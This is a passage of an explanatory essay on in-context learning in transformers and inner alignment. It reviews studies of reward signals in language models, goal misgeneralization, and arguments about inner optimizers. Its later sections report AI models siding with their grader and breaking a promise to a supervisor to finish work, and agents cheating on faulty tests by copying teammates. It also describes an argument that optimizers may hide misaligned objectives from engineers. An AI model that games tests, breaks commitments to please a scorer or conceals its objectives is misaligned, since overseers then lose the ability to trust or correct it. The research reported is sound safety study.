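A critic in a 2023 forum post accepted the single-layer result but doubted that it explained anything about language models. A layer of linear attention can compute only a narrow range of functions, and a gradient step on a linear model is one of them, so it isn't very surprising that training finds it. The match became less exact as the transformers became more realistic. The critic also suspected GD++, which has extra adjustable parameters, of having been chosen because plain gradient descent did not fit. That suspicion is reasonable for the transformer with five separate layers, but less convincing for the one that used the same layer twice, because GD++ also matched that transformer's weights.

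The critic also pointed out that language models face a different kind of problem. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Curie's nationality can't be inferred from the first two sentences, so the examples can only help the model identify the task, as they probably did with GPT-3's arithmetic. In the regression prompts, by contrast, the examples contain all the information needed for the answer.

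Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that there is evidence that some set of weights would make a transformer carry out gradient descent on a given task. They argue that this evidence does not support the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights.

Part of their argument is that the 2022 construction would require more than 99.99% of the numbers in the matrices that produce keys and queries to be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, while far fewer are close to zero in LLaMA itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only the products of certain matrices have to match the construction, and matrices with few zeros can have a product with many. A better objection is that the layer's multiplier has to depend on the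 number of examples. If the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) each appeared twice, a fixed multiplier of 0.2 would give 12 instead of 6, and the construction does not show how a transformer would correct for this.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Order doesn't affect a gradient step that uses all the examples at once, because the step sums their contributions, and 2×3 + 4×6 and 4×6 + 2×3 are both 30. But LLaMA's answers varied considerably across ten orderings of the same eight examples, and more than they did when the researchers adjusted its weights with versions of gradient descent that can depend on order. This is strong evidence against a single step on all the examples, but weaker evidence against learning from one example at a time. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which takes a gradient step after each observation, is very sensitive to order when its learning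 rate is high, and a rule running in the activations might use much larger steps than engineers use in training.

In their most direct comparison, they put between one and eight examples in LLaMA's prompt or trained it on the same examples, then compared its ten most likely continuations. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed this list less than training on them instead did. Training on so few examples also worked badly. In sorting news stories by topic, LLaMA was 42% accurate after training on eight examples and 69% accurate after training on 512, whereas prompting achieved comparable results with far fewer examples.

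This comparison is strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim that giving a model examples in a prompt has the same effect as training it on them. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis that the weights that change belong to a small temporary model in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this possibility by training only selected parts of LLaMA, but they could not test every part that might contain such a model. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

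Other work describes the effect of a prompt as a change of weights without claiming to have found an optimization algorithm. Dherin and colleagues showed that, in a simplified transformer, the context has the same effect on a block of layers as a small temporary change in the block's weights. For example, if part of a network multiplies its input by 3, and the examples in a prompt change that input from 2 to 4, the output rises from 6 to 12. Leaving the input at 2 and changing the weight to 6 would have the same effect. But almost any change of input is equivalent to some change of weights, even if it makes the answer worse. To show that the network is optimizing, researchers also have to show that the change reduces some error.

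### Inference over the tasks seen in training

The main rival account is that a transformer uses the prompt to work out which kind of text it is reading. Xie and colleagues suppose that every document in the training data has a hidden "concept". Biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it then predicts

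$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The model averages the predictions of all concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. As examples accumulate, one concept gets nearly all the probability and determines the answer.

The difficulty is that prompts don't resemble ordinary documents. A biography rarely moves from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the model still finds the right concept if the evidence from each example outweighs the confusion caused by the unnatural transitions between examples. They also trained transformers and an older type of recurrent network on a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts. Both learned to adapt to prompts, but the ability did not emerge when the hidden concepts were removed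 from the data. The order of the examples affected these networks too, so sensitivity to order does not count against this account, although it does count against the explanation based on a single gradient step.

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that drops many of these assumptions. In one result, the error from having to identify the task is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the model and τ is the context length. Doubling the context length halves this limit, while doubling the limit requires squaring N. A model could therefore choose among a very large number of prepared tasks from a fairly short prompt.

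If adaptation only selects among tasks from training, a transformer should fail on tasks unlike any of them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this by training transformers on anywhere from a few linear rules to a very large number of them. They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. With one number per input, these estimate the slope as

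$$\hat w_{\text{seen}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}},\qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\sigma^2}$$

The predictor on the left averages only the slopes w_m from training, giving more weight to those with a smaller total squared error E_m on the prompt. The predictor on the right, ridge regression, allows any slope but gives those near zero a higher prior probability. In both, σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs.

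Suppose that training included only the slopes 1 and 2.5, that σ² is 0.25, and that the prompt again contains (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors are 5 for a slope of 1 and 1.25 for a slope of 2.5, so the left-hand predictor gives the slope of 2.5 about 1,800 times as much weight as the slope of 1 and predicts 7.5 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 10/5.25, or 1.90, and predicts 5.7. This is much closer to 6, the prediction from a slope of 2, which fits both examples exactly.

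In the main experiment, each input had eight numbers and each prompt had up to 16 examples. Transformers trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like a predictor limited to the training rules, and did badly on new ones. As the number of training rules increased, they behaved more like ridge regression, which works equally well on new rules. Training on more prompts without adding rules moved a transformer closer to the limited predictor if the number of rules was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression if it was above.

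Ridge regression is also a Bayesian method, since it gives the best prediction if slopes follow a normal distribution around zero. Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" to mean that the transformers' predictions are not limited to the rules they were trained on. This makes the transformers slightly worse on their training tasks than the left-hand predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss. They could solve new tasks only because training had not fully minimized that loss.

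A preference for simple solutions would explain this. The left-hand predictor needs a list of every rule, which takes 262,144 numbers for 32,768 rules of eight numbers each, while ridge regression needs only a short calculation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes this trade-off, and the results of Raventós and colleagues fit it. The threshold was higher for larger transformers, which can store more rules, and lower when training penalized large weights more heavily. The experiment therefore supports both accounts of adaptation. The transformer selects a stored rule when it was trained on few tasks and calculates one from the examples when it was trained on many.

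A transformer could do both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, since Bayesian inference specifies which answer the evidence supports and gradient descent is one way to compute an answer. In the first example, a single gradient step gave a slope of 2, which is also the exact least-squares solution, 10 divided by 5. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues noted that the algorithm they had identified also finds the most probable model under suitable Bayesian assumptions. Shen and colleagues mention work by Akyürek and colleagues in which small transformers behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like exact least squares.

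Researchers are still pursuing both ideas. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by a form of gradient descent that uses a measure of similarity between inputs. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) presents the two accounts side by side and suggests comparing transformers with almost exact Bayesian predictions on small and medium-sized problems. This comparison would show whether a transformer gives the right answer, but finding out how it does so would still require examining its weights and activations.

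### An objective that cannot be changed

If a transformer does run gradient descent on its prompt, it reduces squared error on data it has already received, while training reduces squared error on data it has yet to receive. These objectives are nearly the same, and reducing one reduces the other as long as the examples resemble what comes next. They differed slightly in the regression prompts where the transformer kept fitting each number to the one before. This had been useful in training, but many of the pairs in these prompts matched an output with an unrelated input. The maze agent that headed for red objects made a similar mistake, but the transformer's mistake led only to a poor prediction.

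None of these transformers is an inner optimizer by the narrower criterion of the learning-rule view, for the same reason that the habituating fish is not. The internal-search view is harder to apply. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as a form of search, so a network that runs several steps of it would seem to qualify if it also represents its objective.

In a discussion of the 2022 paper, nostalgebraist argued that the transformer does not run an optimization algorithm. A program that can compute the slope of any function is very different from one that computes a single function that happens to be the slope of something else. The attention layer is the second kind. It multiplies outputs by inputs and adds up the results, which happens to equal a gradient step on squared error. To reduce absolute error instead, the layer would have to use only the direction of each example's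 error and ignore its size. In the first example, the step would then be 0.2 × (1 + 2), giving a slope of 0.6 and a prediction of 1.8. The layer has no setting that could be switched from "squared" to "absolute". Nostalgebraist considers it vacuous to call such a system an optimizer, because in that sense every program, and even a bottle cap, optimizes something.

This is a good objection to the claim that the layer represents its objective, but it may be too strict as a test for optimizers in general. Flint's program for finding the square root of two also follows the gradient of one fixed function, and Flint still counts it as an optimizing system. Changing a single 2 to a 3 would make it find the square root of three. The outputs in a prompt play a similar role for the attention layer. If they were 3 and 6 instead of 2 and 4, the same layer would move to a slope of 3. A prompt can therefore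 change which answer the layer moves towards, but not the standard for comparing answers. On the looser reading of "explicitly represented", the examples might count as an objective, much as a foreign molecule does for the immune system.

Another participant in the discussion asked what would happen if a transformer could switch between kinds of error when prompted. Suppose three examples all have the input 1, and their outputs are 2, 2 and 8. The best single prediction is 4 to minimize squared error, 2 for absolute error, and 5 for the largest error. A transformer that gave each of these answers on request would satisfy part of nostalgebraist's demand. It might still contain a separate circuit for each kind of error, and the participant doubted that there was a clear boundary between changing a circuit and replacing it. One test would be to describe a fourth kind of error that had never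 appeared in training, because a general optimizer could use the description to choose its prediction and three fixed circuits could not.

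## Whether adaptation follows consequences, and whose objective it serves

The regression prompts contained only correct answers, but a prompt can also include scores for the model's own earlier attempts. Suppose it lists two attempts at 7 # 3 =, first 18, which scored 0, and then 20, which scored 1. A model that now answers 20 may be repeating what scored well, but it may also have recognized the rule or copied the last answer listed. Swapping the two scores helps separate these explanations, because a model that follows the scores should move towards 18, while one that ignores them should answer as before.

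A water flea responds to a chemical cue, while a rat responds to what followed its earlier lever presses. This difference is harder to see in a language model, because the model receives its score as text. Training may have prepared the model to respond to the word "reward", just as evolution prepared the flea to respond to the chemical.

### Reward prediction errors in a language model

An animal that learns from rewards needs some signal of how far each result differs from what it expected. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights trained to predict text. They had it play a game in which a first choice between left and right led to one of two rooms and gave no reward, and a second choice between left and right ended the round with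 a reward. They prompted Llama to maximize its reward. Each of 100 runs had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven. Llama did clearly better than chance and often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion weights stayed at about chance.

To do well, a player has to give the first choice credit for what it leads to. Temporal difference (TD) learning does this with the rule

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

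Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ determines how heavily later rewards count, and α is the learning rate. Suppose going left has an estimated value of 0.5, gives no immediate reward, and leads to a room where the better choice has an estimated value of 1. If γ is 0.9, the error δ is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises the estimate to 0.7. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, the special case where γ is 0, would lower the estimate to 0.25 because it counts only the immediate reward. Llama's choices fitted the TD rule better than the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and far better than a rule that repeats whatever the player has done most often.

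Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that redescribe activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In layer 34 of 80, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so the error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. When they switched this feature off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like those of a TD learner. Switching off the feature with the weakest correlation did not make the choices look less like a TD learner's. Llama therefore seems to use the TD error signal, although a feature unrelated to the task is a weak control.

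In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 simulated TD learners navigating a 25-square grid. It predicted them better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones, and much worse when the researchers switched off four features that tracked the learners' errors. But Llama may track these errors without sharing the learners' aims, as a reader can follow a character's disappointments without wanting what the character wants.

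In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through named places, arranged in three clusters, and had to predict the next place. One feature correlated at 0.60 with the errors of a TD rule that learns which places tend to follow which over the longer run. Switching that feature off lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The same kind of error can therefore be used to predict what comes next without treating any outcome as better than another, as with the fish that habituates. Such predictions can still support goal-directed behaviour. An animal that knows food usually follows a press can, without planning, lower the value of pressing as soon as the food loses its appeal. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that this could explain some of the classic devaluation results.

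In the two-room game, the error concerns reward and affects later choices, so Llama nearly meets the narrower criterion of the learning-rule view. But the prompt supplied the objective. An experimenter could tell Llama to lose as many points as possible and see whether the feature reversed along with the choices. If both reversed, the feature would measure success at whatever task the prompt sets, but if only the choices reversed, it would measure reward itself.

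A model that reasons step by step gets no rewards along the way, so any reward signal during reasoning has to come from its own estimates. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that encode prediction errors during reasoning. To measure these errors, the researchers let the model finish its answer many times from the end of each paragraph. If 30% of the completions that start just before a paragraph succeed, and 80% of those that start just after it do, the paragraph has an error of about +0.5. If the model uses this signal to decide what to write next, the signal would be closer to an animal's own sense of reward than anything in the two-room game.

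### Rewards written into the prompt

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models improve when the prompt contains their own attempts and a score for each. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4.1 made up to 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. After each attempt, a second copy of GPT-4.1 rated every step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24, and the ratings were added to the next prompt. The instructions alternated between trying something different and improving on the best attempts so far.

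By the last attempt, the model had solved 90% of the problems at least once. Independent attempts solved 49%, even with a perfect checker to pick the best. Song and colleagues call this a "duck test", since the process behaves as reinforcement learning should. Results got worse when the prompt kept only the last three attempts or set every reward to zero.

These comparisons do not quite isolate the reward. A model that sees only zeros can still infer that everything it tried has failed. In another comparison, the researchers removed the rewards but also changed the instructions, asking only for answers unlike the earlier ones. In a better test, the model wrote abstracts for scientific papers published after its training, and each attempt was scored on how much of the real abstract it recovered. The model kept improving over 200 attempts, while methods without this kind of learning soon levelled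 off. It could not have remembered the abstracts, so the scores probably guided it.

A transformer can learn in this way. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that attention can weight earlier outputs by their scores, so that high-scoring outputs have more influence on the next one. If the output 18 scored 0 and the output 20 scored 1, only 20 would influence the next one. Like the construction for a gradient step, this is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how much ordinary models rely on the mechanism.

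In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) did swap the scores. They had a model, Qwen-3.5-9B, repeatedly attempt programming problems and tasks in a simulated science laboratory, and they included its earlier attempts in the prompt. As in the earlier work, the model did better with this history than without it. But it improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the rewards, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, and about as much when they used random rewards or none.

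They also gave six models fixed sets of five earlier attempts. The attempts helped in 147 of 360 combinations of a model and a problem, and true rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those 147. This is weaker evidence against an effect of rewards than it looks, because a tie counted against the reward. If rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards should still have come first by luck in at least a third of the 147. The low count suggests there were many ties, perhaps because the model solved the problem under every condition.

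A finer measurement is how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated a particular attempt.

| What the prompt contained | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Earlier attempts with a reversed reward | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Including the worst attempt made the model over four times as likely to produce it again, and adding its low reward reduced the rate only slightly. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate. Their probability measurements support this, since the reward had about 14% of the effect of the attempt itself. The best attempt is a partial exception, because the model repeated it nearly twice as often with its true reward as with a reversed one. The model responds to the reward in the right direction, but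 the example usually has a stronger effect.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this pull in six much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Gumaan, not the models, wrote the faulty calls to software tools. Every model read the same calls, each followed by an error message, in the record of earlier steps. Among four possible next calls, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To separate the influence of the call from that of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral reply that didn't indicate success or failure. The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. Error messages did push the models slightly away from faulty programs, but not from faulty tool calls.

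Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the exact call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. For these small models, a failed action in the prompt works more as a cue to repeat it than as a lesson to avoid it. The strongest models of late 2026 are far larger and may behave differently, but this result means that improvement over a series of attempts is poor evidence of learning from reward.

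### Following a partner into penalties

Even an agent trained by reward can follow a cue when the reward contradicts it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it received its past rewards as input. In training, a partner often visited the spheres with it in the right order, but dropped out partway through some episodes. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone.

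The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed this partner past obstacles, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far lower than an agent moving at random. It could have stopped after the first few penalties and looked for the right order itself. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost far fewer points.

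Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent is still skilled but uses its skill for something other than the intended goal. Their definition does not require an internal search or a represented goal. The agent does adapt in context, learning a new order in every episode without any change to its weights. But it learns the order from the partner, and evidence that the partner is wrong has no apparent effect. Nothing in training had taught it to connect penalties with a bad partner. The agent's earlier designers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, which might teach it to be selective.

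We cannot tell from the experiment whether the agent values following for its own sake. It might treat the partner as evidence of where the rewards are and give far too little weight to the penalties. That would be a mistaken belief, like that of the network that predicted rain in an unfamiliar region. Putting the agent beside a bad partner and a clearly marked correct sphere would help distinguish these explanations. If it still followed the partner, the mistaken-belief explanation would be harder to defend.

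Examples in a prompt can produce a similar failure. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten sample conversations about sums such as j + o − 6. Each sum had two unknown letters, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" It followed the examples, which all contained a question, rather than the prompt's instruction to answer once it knew all the values.

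### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

The design of the sphere experiment happened to separate following the partner from earning reward. It is harder to detect a language model whose objective is to please whatever scores it, because such a model behaves well whenever good behaviour earns a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated pleasing the scorer from behaving well by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

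They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so there was no behaviour to imitate. If R is how often a copy writes code in style f, the researchers measured

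$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants }f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R), and the other party always wants the opposite of the grader. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The contrast is necessary because a helpful model that learned only that graders like a certain style might assume users like it too. The researchers tested the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified the right target, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

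Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader when it disagreed with the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When two of these other parties disagreed, how much o3 favoured one over the other changed much less over training. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

The most serious result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its work only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents stated that the grader rewarded finished work and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap on the logit scale is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

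These versions responded to a change in expected reward before any reward arrived, as a goal-directed rat does when its food loses its appeal. A stored habit of breaking or keeping promises would not have changed with the grader's supposed preferences. The late version also comes closer than the regression transformers to having an objective that can be changed without retraining the whole network, since the same general standard, doing what the grader rewards, can favour opposite actions.

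But the beliefs came from further training, so this is not in-context adaptation. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. However, further training might change more than the intended belief. The evidence also comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of the rat experiment that could be run within a prompt. An agent would first learn which action earns an outcome, and the experimenter would then tell it that the outcome is worthless. According to the paper, agents can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so the experimenter would also have to intervene on the agent's internal workings.

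A large gap also doesn't show why a model sides with its grader. The model may value approval in itself, or seek approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. Any of these motivations could lead a model to break the same promise.

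### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also learn from what happens to others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with fixed weights.

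When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record included an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the code had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

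Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Agents copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted". Most still copied it when the record added that an audit had later overturned this label, though the rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then read the cheats still cheated.

This resembles the result of Kwon and colleagues, in which an example mattered more than its score. Vaid considers two explanations, that the label gives agents permission to cheat and that the code shows them how. The second fits the weak effect of rejection. Removing the labels from an accepted record reduced cheating only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents, which suggests that the label matters little. However, that record still explained that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, so agents could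 infer the missing labels.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because some agents cheated with nothing to copy. Of 68 single agents that read only the sentence about how acceptance works, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and no such sentence. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. If agents only imitated their teammates, honest examples should have made them more honest. These agents seem to have responded to the failure of honest work.

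The experiments with rejected cheats also leave a consequence in place, because every agent could run the visible tests itself and find that a rejected cheat passed, however it was labelled in the record. An agent might reasonably trust the test over the label, so copying a rejected cheat is compatible with seeking a pass. The 34% figure is also hard to interpret because 33% of agents cheated in the first round of an earlier experiment, when their record was still empty but they knew how acceptance worked. A clearer test would use a cheat that no longer passes, to distinguish agents that copy it from agents that seek a pass by looking for a different cheat.

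So the weak effect of rejection suggests copying, but less strongly than the experiments with reversed rewards do. We also can't infer much from it about the objectives of such agents in general. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same accepted cheats, and so had the same method and the same evidence that it worked, but it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The difference must therefore come from how training had prepared each model to use that information.

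### Could a prompt give a model reasons of its own?

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between instinct and learning bears on whose objective such behaviour serves. In *Explaining behavior*, Dretske (1988) distinguishes two kinds of cause. Pressing a doorbell is the triggering cause of the ring, because it explains why the bell rings now. The electrician's work is the structuring cause, because it explains why pressing that button rings a bell rather than opening the garage.

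On Dretske's account, an animal acts for a reason when an internal state controls its movements because of what that state indicates about the world. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only while a light is on, and some state in its brain indicates the light. As the rat gets food for pressing at the right times, this state gains control over pressing because it indicates the light. A state that indicated the time of day would not have gained the same control. The rat's own history therefore explains why the state controls pressing, and the role of the food in that history gives the rat something like a desire as well as a belief.

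A water flea also has an internal state that indicates a predator and makes it grow a helmet. But the flea inherited this connection between the state and the growth. Natural selection produced the connection because similar states had indicated predators to the flea's ancestors, so the reason for it, if there is one, belongs to the lineage and doesn't depend on what the state indicates to this flea.

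In-context adaptation can create new connections between states even though training has already set the weights. In the bandit networks, the activations left by earlier pulls determine how the network responds to the next input. The same loss on the left machine can send one network to the right machine and leave another where it is, depending on the rewards each has received before. Those activations act as a temporary structuring cause, and past rewards put them there. Comparing the networks to the flea, as if a prompt only triggered what training had wired in, overlooks this because it treats the weights as the only thing that can connect one state to another. A rat stores its new connection in synapses, but the argument doesn't seem to require synapses, or a connection that lasts for life. Someone who learned a rule and forgot it an hour later could still have acted on it for a reason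 during that hour.

If this is right, a prompt can meet the condition only when the results of the model's own actions strengthen the relevant connection. The three worked sums connect # with an operation, but no result of the model's actions strengthens that connection. A language model that repeats its worst attempt as readily under a reversed reward doesn't meet the condition either. The bandit networks have the best claim, and Llama in the two-room game has a weaker one because it was told to maximize reward. Someone who shares the mere-response view can still reply that training set up even how rewards change the activations. But evolution also set up how food changes a rat's synapses, and Dretske doesn't think that disqualifies the rat.

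*Content, intention, and explanation* further argues that even if Dretske's theory explains single behaviours, it struggles to explain long sequences whose parts make sense only as steps towards a goal. An agent working through a programming task produces such a sequence. Rewards for earlier single actions may explain each step without explaining why the steps fit together.

The comparison between weights and genes may also mislead here. Natural selection acts on a population over generations, and no individual organism goes through the process. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts one network according to the results of that network's own actions, which looks more like training a rat than the evolution of a species. On that reading, a network could finish training with reasons of its own, without needing a prompt to acquire them. The agent that followed its partner into penalties would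 then have had a reason to follow, because following had led to reward throughout its own past. Its mistake would be continuing to follow after the partner had stopped being a reliable guide.

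## What each answer implies for arguments about inner alignment

If training can give a network an objective of its own, that objective may differ from the one its engineers intended. AI safety researchers build on this possibility in a five-premise argument that a network could do harm even if its base objective was good.

1. Training sometimes produces networks that are themselves optimizers.
2. Good performance in training does not settle what their objectives are, because several objectives would lead to equally good behaviour there.
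3. In new situations, these objectives lead to different behaviour.
4. A capable optimizer pursues its own objective competently in those situations, instead of just breaking down.
5. Some optimizers may conceal the difference by behaving well for as long as bad behaviour would lead engineers to correct them.

The first four premises are enough for the conclusion, and the fifth explains why engineers might not notice the problem in time. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a danger that takes less argument to establish. A network may search for ways to reach an objective even though its programmers never intended it to optimize anything, and the search may lead it to take extreme actions far outside its task.

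The four views of adaptation affect these premises differently.

| View | Training produces optimizers | Training leaves objectives open | The difference shows in new situations | Optimizers pursue it competently | Some conceal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search | Weakens | No effect | Supports | Supports | No effect |
| Learning rule | Supports | No effect | No effect | Supports in part | No effect |
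| Mere response | Weakens | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Disturbance | Makes testable | Supports | Makes testable | Makes testable | No effect |

### A broader definition does not add danger

Defending the first premise with a broad definition of "optimizer" and the fourth with a narrow one can exaggerate the danger. Suppose that two of 100 trained networks would do serious harm by pursuing the wrong objective. If 80 of the 100 count as inner optimizers because they learn from experience, one optimizer in 40 is dangerous. If only four count, because only four search, and both dangerous networks are among them, one optimizer in two is dangerous. Someone who combines the 80 with the one in two will expect 40 dangerous networks instead of two.

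On the learning-rule view, inner optimizers are already common, at least among networks trained on many related tasks. But the bandit networks optimize the same reward that training used, and the regression transformers, if they count at all, reduce an error very close to the training loss. These examples show that training can build optimizers, but not that it builds ones with dangerous objectives.

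Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures are more worrying, because a creature with a bad evaluation network got better at pursuing the wrong thing without any planning. The learning-rule view therefore supports the argument most when a network produces its own evaluation signal, and much less when the signal comes from outside.

Abram Demski drew a more pessimistic conclusion in the 2020 discussion of the bandit experiments. Demski had thought inner alignment failures were rare and unforeseeable, but came to think they were probable after seeing adaptation as a spectrum, with no reason for training to stop partway along it. The spectrum is a good reason to expect more sophisticated adaptation, but a network's adaptation can become much more sophisticated while the network still pursues the reward it was trained on.

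The internal-search view covers fewer networks, and *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that it may cover very few. A short program that searches for a good policy could replace the policy itself if computing power were unlimited, but when computing power is limited, the search uses computation and memory that could have gone towards a better policy. For example, a network limited to 1,000 operations per move could score 50 plans at 20 operations each, or use all 1,000 on one well-trained judgement. The single judgement may well be better, and gradient descent favours short programs only weakly, if at all.

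The Sokoban network is evidence that a limited budget doesn't always rule out search. The post's argument also applies only to search. According to the post, gradient descent might still select for control, even at several levels. A network like that would resemble a very elaborate thermostat and would not be an inner optimizer under the strict definition.

The argument is stronger for networks that do search. A network that computes its behaviour from an objective will keep doing so in situations that training never covered. If the delivery robot had learned the wrong objective, it would use the same ability that got it round a closed corridor to reach the wrong room.

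### A lander that steers for red ground

On the mere-response view, adaptation is not evidence that a network has a further objective. The network may still behave badly in new situations, so the argument for risk has to start from how networks generalize. *Malign generalization without internal search* (Barnett, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a "switch case agent" that repeatedly works out which state the world is in and carries out the actions stored for that state.

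Barnett's agent learns to land a spacecraft in a simple simulator. Two flags mark a true landing pad, but in training every pad is also red, and the agent learns to use the colour. If the red ground is to its left, it runs its left thruster at 45% and its right thruster at 50%. If the red ground is to its right, it swaps these settings, and if it is directly above the red ground, it runs both thrusters at 35%. When a crater is painted red and the landing pad blue, the agent steers the spacecraft smoothly into the crater.

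The lander never compares options, so it isn't an optimizer under the strict definition, but it fails in the same way as the maze agent that preferred red objects to blue doors. We could say that it is mistaken about where the pad is, or that it has a goal opposed to ours. Barnett regards both as ways of modelling the agent, not descriptions of what happens inside it. The lander located the red ground correctly, so better information about the world would not by itself fix the failure.

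One objection is that an agent this simple could not do much harm. If a ridge stood between the lander and the crater, the three rules would steer it into the ridge, whereas a planner looking for red ground would go round. Barnett replies that the same outer loop could call powerful subroutines, such as a theorem prover or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. With a route finder, the lander could get past the ridge too. The route finder would work correctly, and the fault would lie in the outer loop, which gave it the wrong destination.

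Hubinger answered that this is still optimization, with a switch statement determining the objective. Barnett thought that description unnatural. Suppose someone is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could say this person maximizes the chance of being a doctor after heads and a lawyer after tails, but that adds nothing to the instruction. We could likewise say that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its code makes it display.

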